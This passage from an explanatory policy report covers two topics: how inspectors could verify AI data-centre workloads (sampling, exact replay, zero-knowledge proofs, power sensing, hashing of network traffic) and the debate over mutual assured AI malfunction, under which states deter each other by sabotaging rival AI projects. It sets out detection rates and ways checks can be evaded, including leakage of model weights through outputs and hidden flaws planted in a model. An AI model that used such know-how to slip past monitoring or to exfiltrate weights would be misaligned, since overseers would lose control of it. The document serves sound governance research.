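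| Number of checks | 1% illicit | 0.1% illicit | 0.01% illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. With 10,000 checks, the verifier would repeat only one request in 1.7 million, yet would almost certainly notice if a thousandth of the work was illicit.

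But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work equals 1,000 chips running all the time. On the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 chips would need about 40 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, however, then two years from now the same chips could reach that capability in less than five months. A 1% limit on cheating might therefore be strict enough today but much too loose by 2028.

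A large training run lasts for months, which helps the verifier because it can check every day. At 300 checks a day, it would make 30,000 checks in 100 days, giving it about a 95% chance of catching a steady violation involving 0.01% of the chips, or ten out of 100,000.

These figures hold only if a check always detects a violation in the work it examines. If checks detect only half of the violations they examine, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation, and the verifier needs 600 to get back to 95%. Random sampling also can't find work that is missing from the record, so the verifier has to compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done. If the recorded work accounts for only half of what a group of chips could have done, the prover should have to show that the remaining capacity was idle. Power meters can help, because busy chips use more electricity.

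### What researchers have tested

The most basic technical problem in repeating a computation is that an honest repeat may not give exactly the same result. Chips round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. For example, a machine that rounds every result to a whole number gets 1,000 when it adds 0.4 to 1,000, and still gets 1,000 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 0.8 to 1, and the total is 1,001. An AI chip does billions of these additions, and the rounding differences sometimes change a word in the answer.

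One response is to tolerate small differences and measure how much hidden information they could carry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. For the largest model, checked answers could carry less than 0.5% of the hidden information that unchecked answers could, which would make theft at least 200 times slower. But a very large site produces so much text that it could still leak a lot. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculated that, in the worst case, a group of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to carry a terabyte of weights in under three days.

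It would be better to remove the differences, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows are not random. If the prover records which chips and software it used and how many requests it processed together, ordinary software can imitate the chip's rounding and reproduce the answer exactly. In the paper, Cankaya demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and did not try to make the software fast. Speed matters less than it might seem, because the verifier repeats so little of the work. If the method also works for frontier models, an honest answer should always match, and a mismatch will be much stronger evidence of cheating.

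A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could remove the need to repeat the work. The prover could publish a proof that a certain model produced a certain answer, and the verifier could check it without a sealed room or access to the model. Such proofs used to take far too much computing power, but a system called zkLLM, published in 2024, proved a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds on one Nvidia chip.

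In November 2026 Anthropic released a working prototype called FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answer. That is too much for every answer but practical for a sample. If the ratio held for the model in Cankaya's example, 10,000 proofs a day would take less than 0.01% of the site's computing power. However, proving that a model gave a particular answer does not rule out other work on the building's other chips.

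Power measurements could help an inspector check a data centre's work without learning its secrets. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around the cable that supplies an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson then built a program to detect forbidden work, using only examples of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes of training, usually within about three seconds.

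It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, however, and a verifier could reduce the number of false alarms by looking for patterns across many chips, since a large training run uses thousands of them. Kimpson found that the method depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording caused constant false alarms, which would be obvious, but a corrupted one could cause the program to miss hidden training.

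### Designs and unfinished pilots

These experiments test separate parts of a verification system. Nobody has yet shown that a complete one works against a determined opponent.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed the device that would sit on a data centre's cables. It would strip the traffic of details that might carry hidden messages, then hash the rest. They have simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data centre cable carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. Closing the gap looks like an engineering problem, because other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at full speed, and the Frankfurt stock exchange already records its network traffic in a similar way. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. But no one has yet built the complete device and let experts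 attack it.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out a related design. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. The better the prediction, the less room the output leaves for the results of secret work, and if a permitted model predicts every word exactly, there is none. This gives the verifier an upper limit on what could have leaked, without having to identify every kind of cheating in advance. The computation could be rerun in an enclosure that either side controls, or a zero-knowledge proof could replace the rerun. The paper includes a plan for a prototype but no experimental results.

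Two companies are trying to turn such designs into working systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It is also working on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped and so holds no undeclared model.

Lucid Computing, a startup, plans to install monitoring equipment on two servers, which hold 16 H100 chips in total, at a research institute funded by a European government. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists three claims that the company wants to verify: where the chips are, what they are used for, and which model they have loaded. The company aims to estimate computing work from power use to within 10%, and to detect any unauthorised move of the chips. The institute will keep its planned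 attacks on the system secret from Lucid Computing, and the results will be public even if the system fails. These conditions make the test more useful than a demonstration that a company runs for itself.

The project will take 18 months, and neither company has yet announced results from its pilot. Lucid Computing says that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, and that nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites Amodo's own progress review, which found delays in physical inspections, in installing taps and in securing the computers that repeat the work. Attack tests on recomputation had not begun.

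### Training is harder to check

A chatbot's answer takes a few chips and a few seconds, and the verifier can repeat it on its own. In training, thousands of chips work together on each step, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. To repeat a stretch of training, the verifier needs a copy of the model saved at the start of that stretch, the same data in the same order, and perhaps a very large group of computers. The monitored boundary also has to be much larger. Cankaya estimates it might have to surround the whole cluster, unless taps can record the internal cables, which carry far more data.

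Some researchers would therefore verify only inference at first. The prover would show that its chips were running approved models and nothing else, which would be enough to support a pause on training. Verifying training would allow a more flexible agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) considers training technically harder to verify but warns against relying almost entirely on verifying inference. If governments can verify only a complete ban on training, they can't make a deal that permits some of it, and many will want to keep training models for medicine, weather forecasting and defence.

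An inference-only agreement would also leave out some of the most worrying work. A hundred thousand copies of an approved model could be doing AI research, and all of them would pass a check on which model was running, so the verifier would have to look at what the copies were doing. Cankaya suggests that AI systems inside the sealed area could read the sampled conversations and report only whether they broke a rule. But the text of a conversation may not show whether its purpose is harmful, as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the persuasive email suggests.

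### When an error looks like cheating

A check can fail because the prover cheated, a component broke, or the sealed computers made a mistake, and the verifier can't tell which from the failure alone. Suppose an honest computation fails to match once in 10,000 attempts. At 300 checks a day, the verifier would see about 11 false alarms a year. At 10,000 checks a day, it would see about one a day. More checks catch smaller violations but also produce more accusations against honest states.

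If the verifier treats each of these alarms as a violation, the treaty won't last long. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against drawing firm conclusions from ambiguous evidence. But if both sides get used to dismissing alarms as faults, a cheat can explain away a real violation in the same way. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the usual error rate before the agreement starts, and to settle in advance how much more the prover must disclose after each failure. The choice of procedure is partly a political question, which the working paper leaves open. Exact replay would help a great deal, because it would remove the most common innocent explanation for an alarm.

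### Phones, drones and weapons

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also propose a "digital perimeter" that records a cluster's traffic. They are much less hopeful about inspecting small devices and weapons. A large data centre stays in one place and has a limited number of cables, so inspectors can put a boundary around it. Devices such as phones and drones number in the millions, can run a small model on a single chip, and do most of their work without sending data over a cable that anyone could monitor.

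Armies also can't safely let a rival inspect their weapons. An inspector who learned how a drone recognises its targets might learn how to hide from it. And even if the inspector found nothing forbidden, the army could install different software the next day. An agreement on training frontier models could therefore be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, even though governments have been discussing the weapons for much longer.

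### Inspection with simpler tools

If governments agreed to pause training tomorrow, they would have to do without most of these tools. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks such a pause would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. This crude approach would be fairly reliable, because a data centre without power can't train anything and an inspector can see that it is off without access to its files. But it would cause enormous disruption, since the same buildings also run everyday services. Better tools would let data centres reopen for permitted work.

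A less drastic option is to audit companies' own records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this might work. Companies already keep logs of which jobs run on which chips. An agreement to slow down could, for example, require a company to cut the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and auditors would check the logs for that change.

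Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error for Anthropic at the end of 2025 would have been about 71,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run like Grok 4's in less than seven months. Such an audit could reveal a large change in a company's priorities, but it could miss a secret project. It would work best where a government can demand documents and prosecute people who falsify them, which no government can do to a rival state.

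Rival states have to agree on how much inspection each will accept, and that can be harder than designing the inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven, while the Soviet Union, which suspected the inspectors of being spies, offered three. That summer they gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's borders. Underground testing continued for almost thirty years.

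## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to stop a race to superintelligence?

States can threaten each other even when they cannot agree on inspections, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use such threats to restrain the race to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published the proposal in March 2025. Under their plan, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state would have little reason to bid for dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project.

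### What a deterrent threat needs

A government facing a threat compares what it expects from going ahead with what it expects from holding back. Schaub explains in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009) that deterrence works when the threat makes going ahead look worse. The threatening state therefore needs the means to carry out its threat. It must also convince its rival that it is willing to do so, because following through usually hurts the threatening state too. And the rival has to understand which action will bring the response.

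MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds two conditions that the forbidden action, or red line, must meet. The threatening state must be able to see when its rival crosses the line, and the rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it. An invasion of Taiwan meets both conditions fairly well, so the United States can try to deter one while staying vague about whether it would fight.

Threats can fail because they are unclear. In 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea out of the area he said the United States would defend, and North Korea invaded that summer. Threats can also provoke the other side. Schaub gives the example of Khrushchev, who sent nuclear missiles to Cuba to deter an American attack he believed was coming.

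Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm a rival even if its action succeeds, for example by imposing economic sanctions after a successful invasion. Deterrence by denial means threatening to make the action fail, for example by stationing strong forces on a border so that an attacker can see it would probably lose. RAND's *What Deters and Why* (2018) reports that some classic theorists think denial is more persuasive, because a rival can see the forces but has to guess whether a state would carry out a punishment.

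MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because the sabotage is meant to stop the AI project itself. Ordinary denial, such as stationing troops at a border, is reassuring because it harms nobody who stays on their own side. MAIM lacks much of that reassurance because sabotage requires attacking something inside another country. At its most extreme, it also moves toward deterrence by punishment, because states would threaten targets unrelated to AI.

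### Threatened by success and by failure

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote to accompany their paper, argues that the United States might rationally threaten sabotage if it knew China was about to automate AI research completely. If China lost control of the resulting superintelligence, the AI could endanger Americans as much as Chinese. If China kept control, it might gain weapons that overcome America's nuclear deterrent. The article predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would reason the same way about an American project.

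People who disagree about alignment can accept this argument, because those who expect AI to be controllable can fear domination and those who don't can fear catastrophe. But both governments must believe that superintelligence would be extremely powerful, which Fearon, for one, doubts.

Promises are unlikely to remove the fear. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its word without consequences. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a version without that rule, but doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint.

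### Why the proposal is also a forecast

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default situation, meaning that states will drift into it without signing anything. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military hackers already prepare attacks on it, so both can start on AI without a new doctrine. Barnett and Scher, who would prefer a halt, also think mutual threats of sabotage may be a default.

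In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he was describing a later situation, once more leaders had come to take powerful AI seriously. He did not claim that governments already thought this way.

Delaney separates the forecast that states will behave like this from the recommendation that they should, and tries to put a number on the forecast:

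1. There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
2. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
3. If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, so the whole sequence probably won't happen, even though each step is more likely than not. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that "default" is too strong a word. Delaney adds that Russia might be more willing to attack than China because it has less hope of competing in AI by other means.

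### Why large data centres are hard to protect

The threat is credible only if sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it would, because frontier AI depends on enormous buildings that are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, on companies with lax security, and on a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

A state could try to bury its data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, several times what Colossus 2 cost. Rivals could interfere during the years of construction, and hackers and disloyal staff would still be a threat once the site was finished. Upgrading the chips would also be very difficult.

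Protection is still possible. The argument is that a state in a race can't accept the delay, since the time and money it spends on fortification leave less for AI. The argument applies best to a single huge site. If a developer spread its training over a hundred small ones, as it might for other reasons, a saboteur would have to disrupt many of them to have the same effect.

### The escalation ladder

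Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses from the mildest to the most dangerous. Strategists call such an arrangement an escalation ladder:

| Rung | What the state does | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival's project is doing | Little, since states expect it |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly slows or spoils the work | Exposure and a diplomatic crisis |
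| Open cyberattack | Visibly disrupts the data centre or its power supply | Retaliation in kind |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroys the site by force | War |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | A wider war, possibly nuclear |

A state would normally start with mild measures and escalate only if its rival carried on. This gives the rival chances to back down and shows the threatening state whether milder measures are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they are not advocating attacks, and in the interview Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" because cyberattacks could be enough. But the possibility of harsher measures still affects how well cyberattacks work, because a developer that was sure its rival would never go beyond hacking could put all its effort into keeping hackers out.

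Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They would tolerate research in which people use AI as an assistant. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to notice and respond. Critics doubt this timeline and question whether the line between the two kinds of research is clear.

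### Keeping the standoff stable

States that sabotage each other could stumble into a war that neither wanted, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss the escalation ladder in advance. If China already knew that the United States would answer a certain kind of project with a cyberattack on it, China would be less likely to mistake the attack for the start of an invasion. They also want the United States to improve its spying and its cyberweapons, because a state that could stop a rival only with missiles might have to choose between using them and doing nothing.

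Their least intuitive advice is to leave data centres vulnerable. The reasoning resembles that of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A state that made its AI project immune to attack could race without fear of being stopped, so its rivals might strike before it finished the protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals would have only the threat of missiles left.

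For similar reasons, Hendrycks does not urge AI companies to make themselves secure against a superpower. In the interview with Frazier, he said this would take years, drive away many of their foreign researchers and make the situation less stable. But weak security also helps criminals and terrorists, whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep away from dangerous models. A company could try to protect itself against criminals but not against the best foreign intelligence services. Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of security among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. This would be difficult, because criminals could get a model from a spy agency that had stolen it, without breaking into the company themselves.

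In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would gain less by attacking it.

Governments could put large data centres in remote places with their own power supplies, so that an attack on one would not cut off electricity to hospitals and homes. This is similar to city avoidance, a policy favoured by some Cold War nuclear planners, which meant aiming at military bases instead of cities.

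A saboteur also has to distinguish a superintelligence project from a data centre used to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to check this, perhaps by AI systems that would report only their conclusion. They take the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 as a precedent. Its members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory, so that each could check that the others were not preparing an attack.

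Finally, deterrence works only on leaders who care about the consequences. A terrorist group with a large stock of chips might not care, so Hendrycks and colleagues want tight controls on chip sales and smuggling. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate on this, since neither gains if terrorists can use AI to design a virus.

### How MAIM compares with mutual assured destruction

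Hendrycks says that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, the usual abbreviation for mutual assured destruction. The two have less in common than their names:

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Action to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Threat | Destroy the attacker's country | Disable the AI project |
| Type of deterrence | Punishment | Mostly denial |
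| When a state acts | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The ability to find and disrupt a project |
| Evidence that the line is crossed | Missiles or explosions | Intelligence about research |
| Need to know who attacked | Essential | Not essential for covert sabotage |
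| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Until states can set up something more stable |

MAIM would operate alongside mutual assured destruction. The nuclear powers would keep their weapons, which would give each of them a strong reason to avoid the most extreme forms of escalation.

The most important difference between MAIM and mutual assured destruction is timing. Under mutual assured destruction, each side had to act only if the other attacked, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before it suffers any harm, against a project that might have failed anyway. This is a preventive attack, made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

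Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from deterrence by retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to invest in it, even if it never learns who caused the failure. This is a fair reply for covert sabotage. But an anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the victim may blame a fault in its own equipment. A state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to reveal itself at some point.

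### How reliable does the sabotage have to be?

An example with invented numbers shows what the threat has to achieve. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100, loses 10 by trying to build it, whether or not it succeeds, and values holding back at 20. Let q be the probability that sabotage stops the attempt.

1. The state gets 100 with probability 1 − q and pays 10 in any case, so racing is worth 100 × (1 − q) − 10, which equals 90 − 100q.
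2. Racing is better than holding back if 90 − 100q is greater than 20.
3. That is true only if q is less than 0.7, so racing pays only if sabotage succeeds less than 70% of the time.

Now suppose the state fears that holding back would let its rival pull ahead, and that this lowers the value of holding back to −5. Racing is then the better choice if 90 − 100q is greater than −5, which is true for any q below 0.95. Saboteurs who succeed 80% of the time would deter the state in the first case but not in the second.

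| Value of holding back | Sabotage success rate at which racing stops paying |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 0 | 90% |
| −5 | 95% |
| −10 | 100% |
| Below −10 | No rate is high enough |

In the last row, a state that expects to lose more than 10 by holding back would race even if it were certain to fail, because a failed attempt loses it only 10. To deter it, its rivals would have to add punishment. If they could impose a further loss of 30 on any attempt, the threshold in the −5 case would fall from 95% to 65%, but they would also be threatening much more than an AI project.

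Reassuring a state about its rival lowers the success rate that sabotage needs to deter racing, without any such threat. Suppose that holding back is worth 20 to the state if the rival never gets superintelligence and −80 if it does. If the state sees a 25% chance that the rival gets it, holding back is worth −5 on average. At 5%, holding back would be worth 15, and sabotage would have to succeed only 75% of the time instead of 95%. In this example, lowering the state's estimate of its rival's chances by 20 percentage points helps deterrence as much as raising the success rate of sabotage by 20 points.

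A state can get some of this reassurance from its own ability to sabotage its rival. If the United States could reliably stop a Chinese project, it would have less to fear from holding back, so China could deter it more easily. The threat therefore has to be mutual. Barnett and Scher likewise think that stability requires both sides to have enough visibility into each other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

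Deterrence also depends on the size of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which the costs of winning can exceed the benefits, for instance because the winner may lose control of its AI. If that risk reduced the value of the prize in the example from 100 to 60, a 50% success rate for sabotage would deter a state that valued holding back at 20. Deterring a state that valued it at −5 would still require a rate of about 92%, so greater awareness of the danger does less to deter states that also fear their rivals.

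The example treats sabotage as final, although a developer might repair the damage and try again. It also ignores the chance that a state races and still loses to its rival, and it uses numbers that real leaders would not know. But the history of more ordinary threats supports the point about reassurance. *What Deters and Why* examined 39 American efforts since 1945 to protect other countries from attack, along with four detailed case studies, and concluded that aggressors seem to act out of desperation more often than opportunism. When Soviet leaders considered invading Afghanistan in 1979, they were so afraid of losing a client state that they played down the risks of the invasion.

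### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to lead towards verification. At first, each side would rely on its own spies. But spies make mistakes, and a state that sabotaged a harmless data centre would start a crisis needlessly. The data centre's owner would rather prove it harmless than have it attacked. Both sides would therefore gain from inspections, and the threat of sabotage would give each the leverage to demand them. Inspections would also make holding back more attractive, because each side could see that the other was doing the same.

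Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "organic pathway" to cooperation. They doubt that governments will build a verification system unless something pushes them to. They also think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. A standing threat of sabotage would give them a way to stop violations. Delaney agrees that both countries in such a standoff would benefit from verification, since without it each would be tempted to break out in secret before the other did.

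Nuclear arms control developed in roughly this order, from threats to satellite checks to inspectors, but it took decades. Governments might have only a few years before AI systems can do research on their own. MIRI also finds the reasoning circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, but would get inspections only if a threat succeeded. Satellites and spies partly solve this problem, since finding a very large data centre might be enough to justify a demand to look inside.

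If the standoff held, it would not have to end in a permanent ban. Hendrycks suggested in the interview that states might eventually let AI systems take over AI research if several countries took part, or if they had clear arrangements for sharing the benefits.

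## Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace or start a war?

Most critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) accept that states would fear a rival's superintelligence, but doubt that threats of sabotage would make anyone safer. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence, because states in a race would spy on each other, misread each other and consider attacks even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. The reply has merit, and it suggests that a fair test of each objection is whether open threats of sabotage make a race more dangerous than it would be without them.

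### Progress that rivals can't see

A state has to notice a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that governments will watch chips and data centres while the important advances come from new algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 when it released R1, a model it had built for much less than comparable American models cost. Monitoring is also harder because frontier research is spread across a dozen or more American developers, and because a state that fears sabotage has good reason to understate its progress. Spying itself creates tension, because a spy who can read a laboratory's results can also steal them.

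A government monitoring a rival's AI work could raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was trying to build superintelligence, or it might not notice a new training method until too late. Arnold expects the fear of missing something to push governments towards attacking on weak evidence, and each would know that the other was under the same pressure.

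Most alarms about a rival's secret AI project could be false. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is secretly running a forbidden project. Spies detect such a project 80% of the time, and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when there isn't one. Over 1,000 such years, they would detect 40 of the 50 real projects and raise 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of their alarms would be right. If a second, equally good and independent source had to agree, about 77% of alarms would be right, but the two sources would catch only 64% of real projects.

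Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race, and that talks, inspections and gradual escalation would reduce the danger. They are right that spies can be wrong without MAIM. But a threat of sabotage gives developers a new reason to hide their work, and it gives governments a plan for acting on what their spies tell them. This matters much more if a government would respond to a false alarm with a missile than if it would respond with more spying.

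### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja want to forbid fully automated AI research. David Abecassis, who wrote the critique from MIRI, objects that a state can approach this line in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic known as salami slicing. Developers are already automating research gradually, and Abecassis expects the resulting speed-up to keep growing smoothly. A company that builds a better programming model also builds a better AI researcher, whether or not it means to. The company can't reliably predict how good the model will be, and a foreign government knows even less. The company can also improve the model further after training.

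Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. States could begin with a vague line and clarify it in talks. If the talks failed, they could use a mild act of sabotage to signal to a rival that it had gone too far. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get an aircraft shot down, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

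These are good examples of vague threats that work, but they involve events that everybody can see, such as a blackout in New York. It is much harder to establish whether a laboratory has moved from mostly to fully automated research, and its own managers might disagree. A government could therefore cross a rival's line without knowing it, or sincerely believe that the rival had invented a pretext.

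Abecassis also fears that the last stage could be too quick to interrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have fully automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence. A government that needed one month to confirm the evidence and another to decide would have ten months left to act if the process took a year, but would be too late if it took six weeks. Nobody has good evidence about which timeline is more realistic.

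MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, which outsiders could check far more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines if the final stage proved too fast. But an earlier line would forbid a lot of ordinary AI work, so states would have to threaten factories and data centres that break no rule today.

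### What does a state lose by stopping?

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised a more basic doubt about whether the threat of sabotage would deter racing. They argued that a state has little to lose by racing if the punishment is losing its AI project and the only way to avoid that punishment is to give the project up.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. That state would have to divert money from research to protection. Its rivals could also direct their threats at the riskiest methods, which would push it towards safer ones. And if it ignored repeated warnings and refused to talk, its rivals would know its intentions.

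This reply implicitly changes the aim of MAIM from preventing a race to slowing one. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, where players act as governments, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen an exercise in which spying, hacking or even air strikes stopped AI development, though he calls this a limited sample.

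But the objection is overstated, because a state would generally lose less by stopping than by being sabotaged. If it stops short of automated research, it keeps its data centres, the AI services its companies sell and tolerable relations with its rivals, all of which it could lose if its project were attacked. The losses are similar only for a government that wants nothing from AI except dominance.

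Threats might also provoke the race they are meant to prevent. The three RAND researchers warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably block the attack, so the threat rewards whoever moves fastest.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the RAND researchers' description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive". They see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, which they consider the real aggression. That may be a sound moral argument, but it doesn't make sabotage any less likely to start a war.

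### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear strike is almost certain to do terrible damage, while an attack on an AI project might achieve very little. A developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. MIRI adds that developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

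Suppose an attack on the first day of a 100-day training run disables some of the chips and the rest carry on at the same speed:

| Share of chips disabled | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| 11% | 112 days |
| 50% | 200 days |
| 90% | 1,000 days |

Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran, probably affected 11% of the centrifuges within its reach, according to MIRI. A saboteur who did no better against an AI project would delay it by less than two weeks. To stop the project for years, the saboteur would have to disable nearly all its chips and prevent the developer from replacing them.

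A state could also interfere without destroying chips. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize the supply chain, which a powerful state could disrupt for much longer than a single attack would last. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or simply claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing a model's weights is also a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the leader's advantage. Together, these methods could plausibly delay a project by months, but it is much harder to see how they would stop a determined superpower for good.

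The saboteur must also expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as proof that vague red lines can deter, but if it discourages China from attacking the American power grid, it may also discourage China from attacking an American data centre. An attack mild enough to avoid serious retaliation may be too mild to stop the project. This seems to be the most serious difficulty with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the saboteur can escalate gradually, but this only partly resolves the difficulty, because the victim can do the same.

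Wildeford and Delaney also expect victims to struggle to identify their attackers, especially if AI can imitate the habits of another country's hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an anonymous attack still disrupts the project. But the victim will probably suspect somebody. If Russia sabotaged an American project and left traces that pointed to China, the United States might retaliate against China.

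### If only missiles remain

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to sabotage rival AI projects mainly by hacking, so that nobody has to use missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that states could keep relying on hacking. A well-funded AI project could use many AI systems to find and repair flaws in its own software. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. A state that had only missiles left might hit the wrong building because its rival had moved the dangerous work elsewhere.

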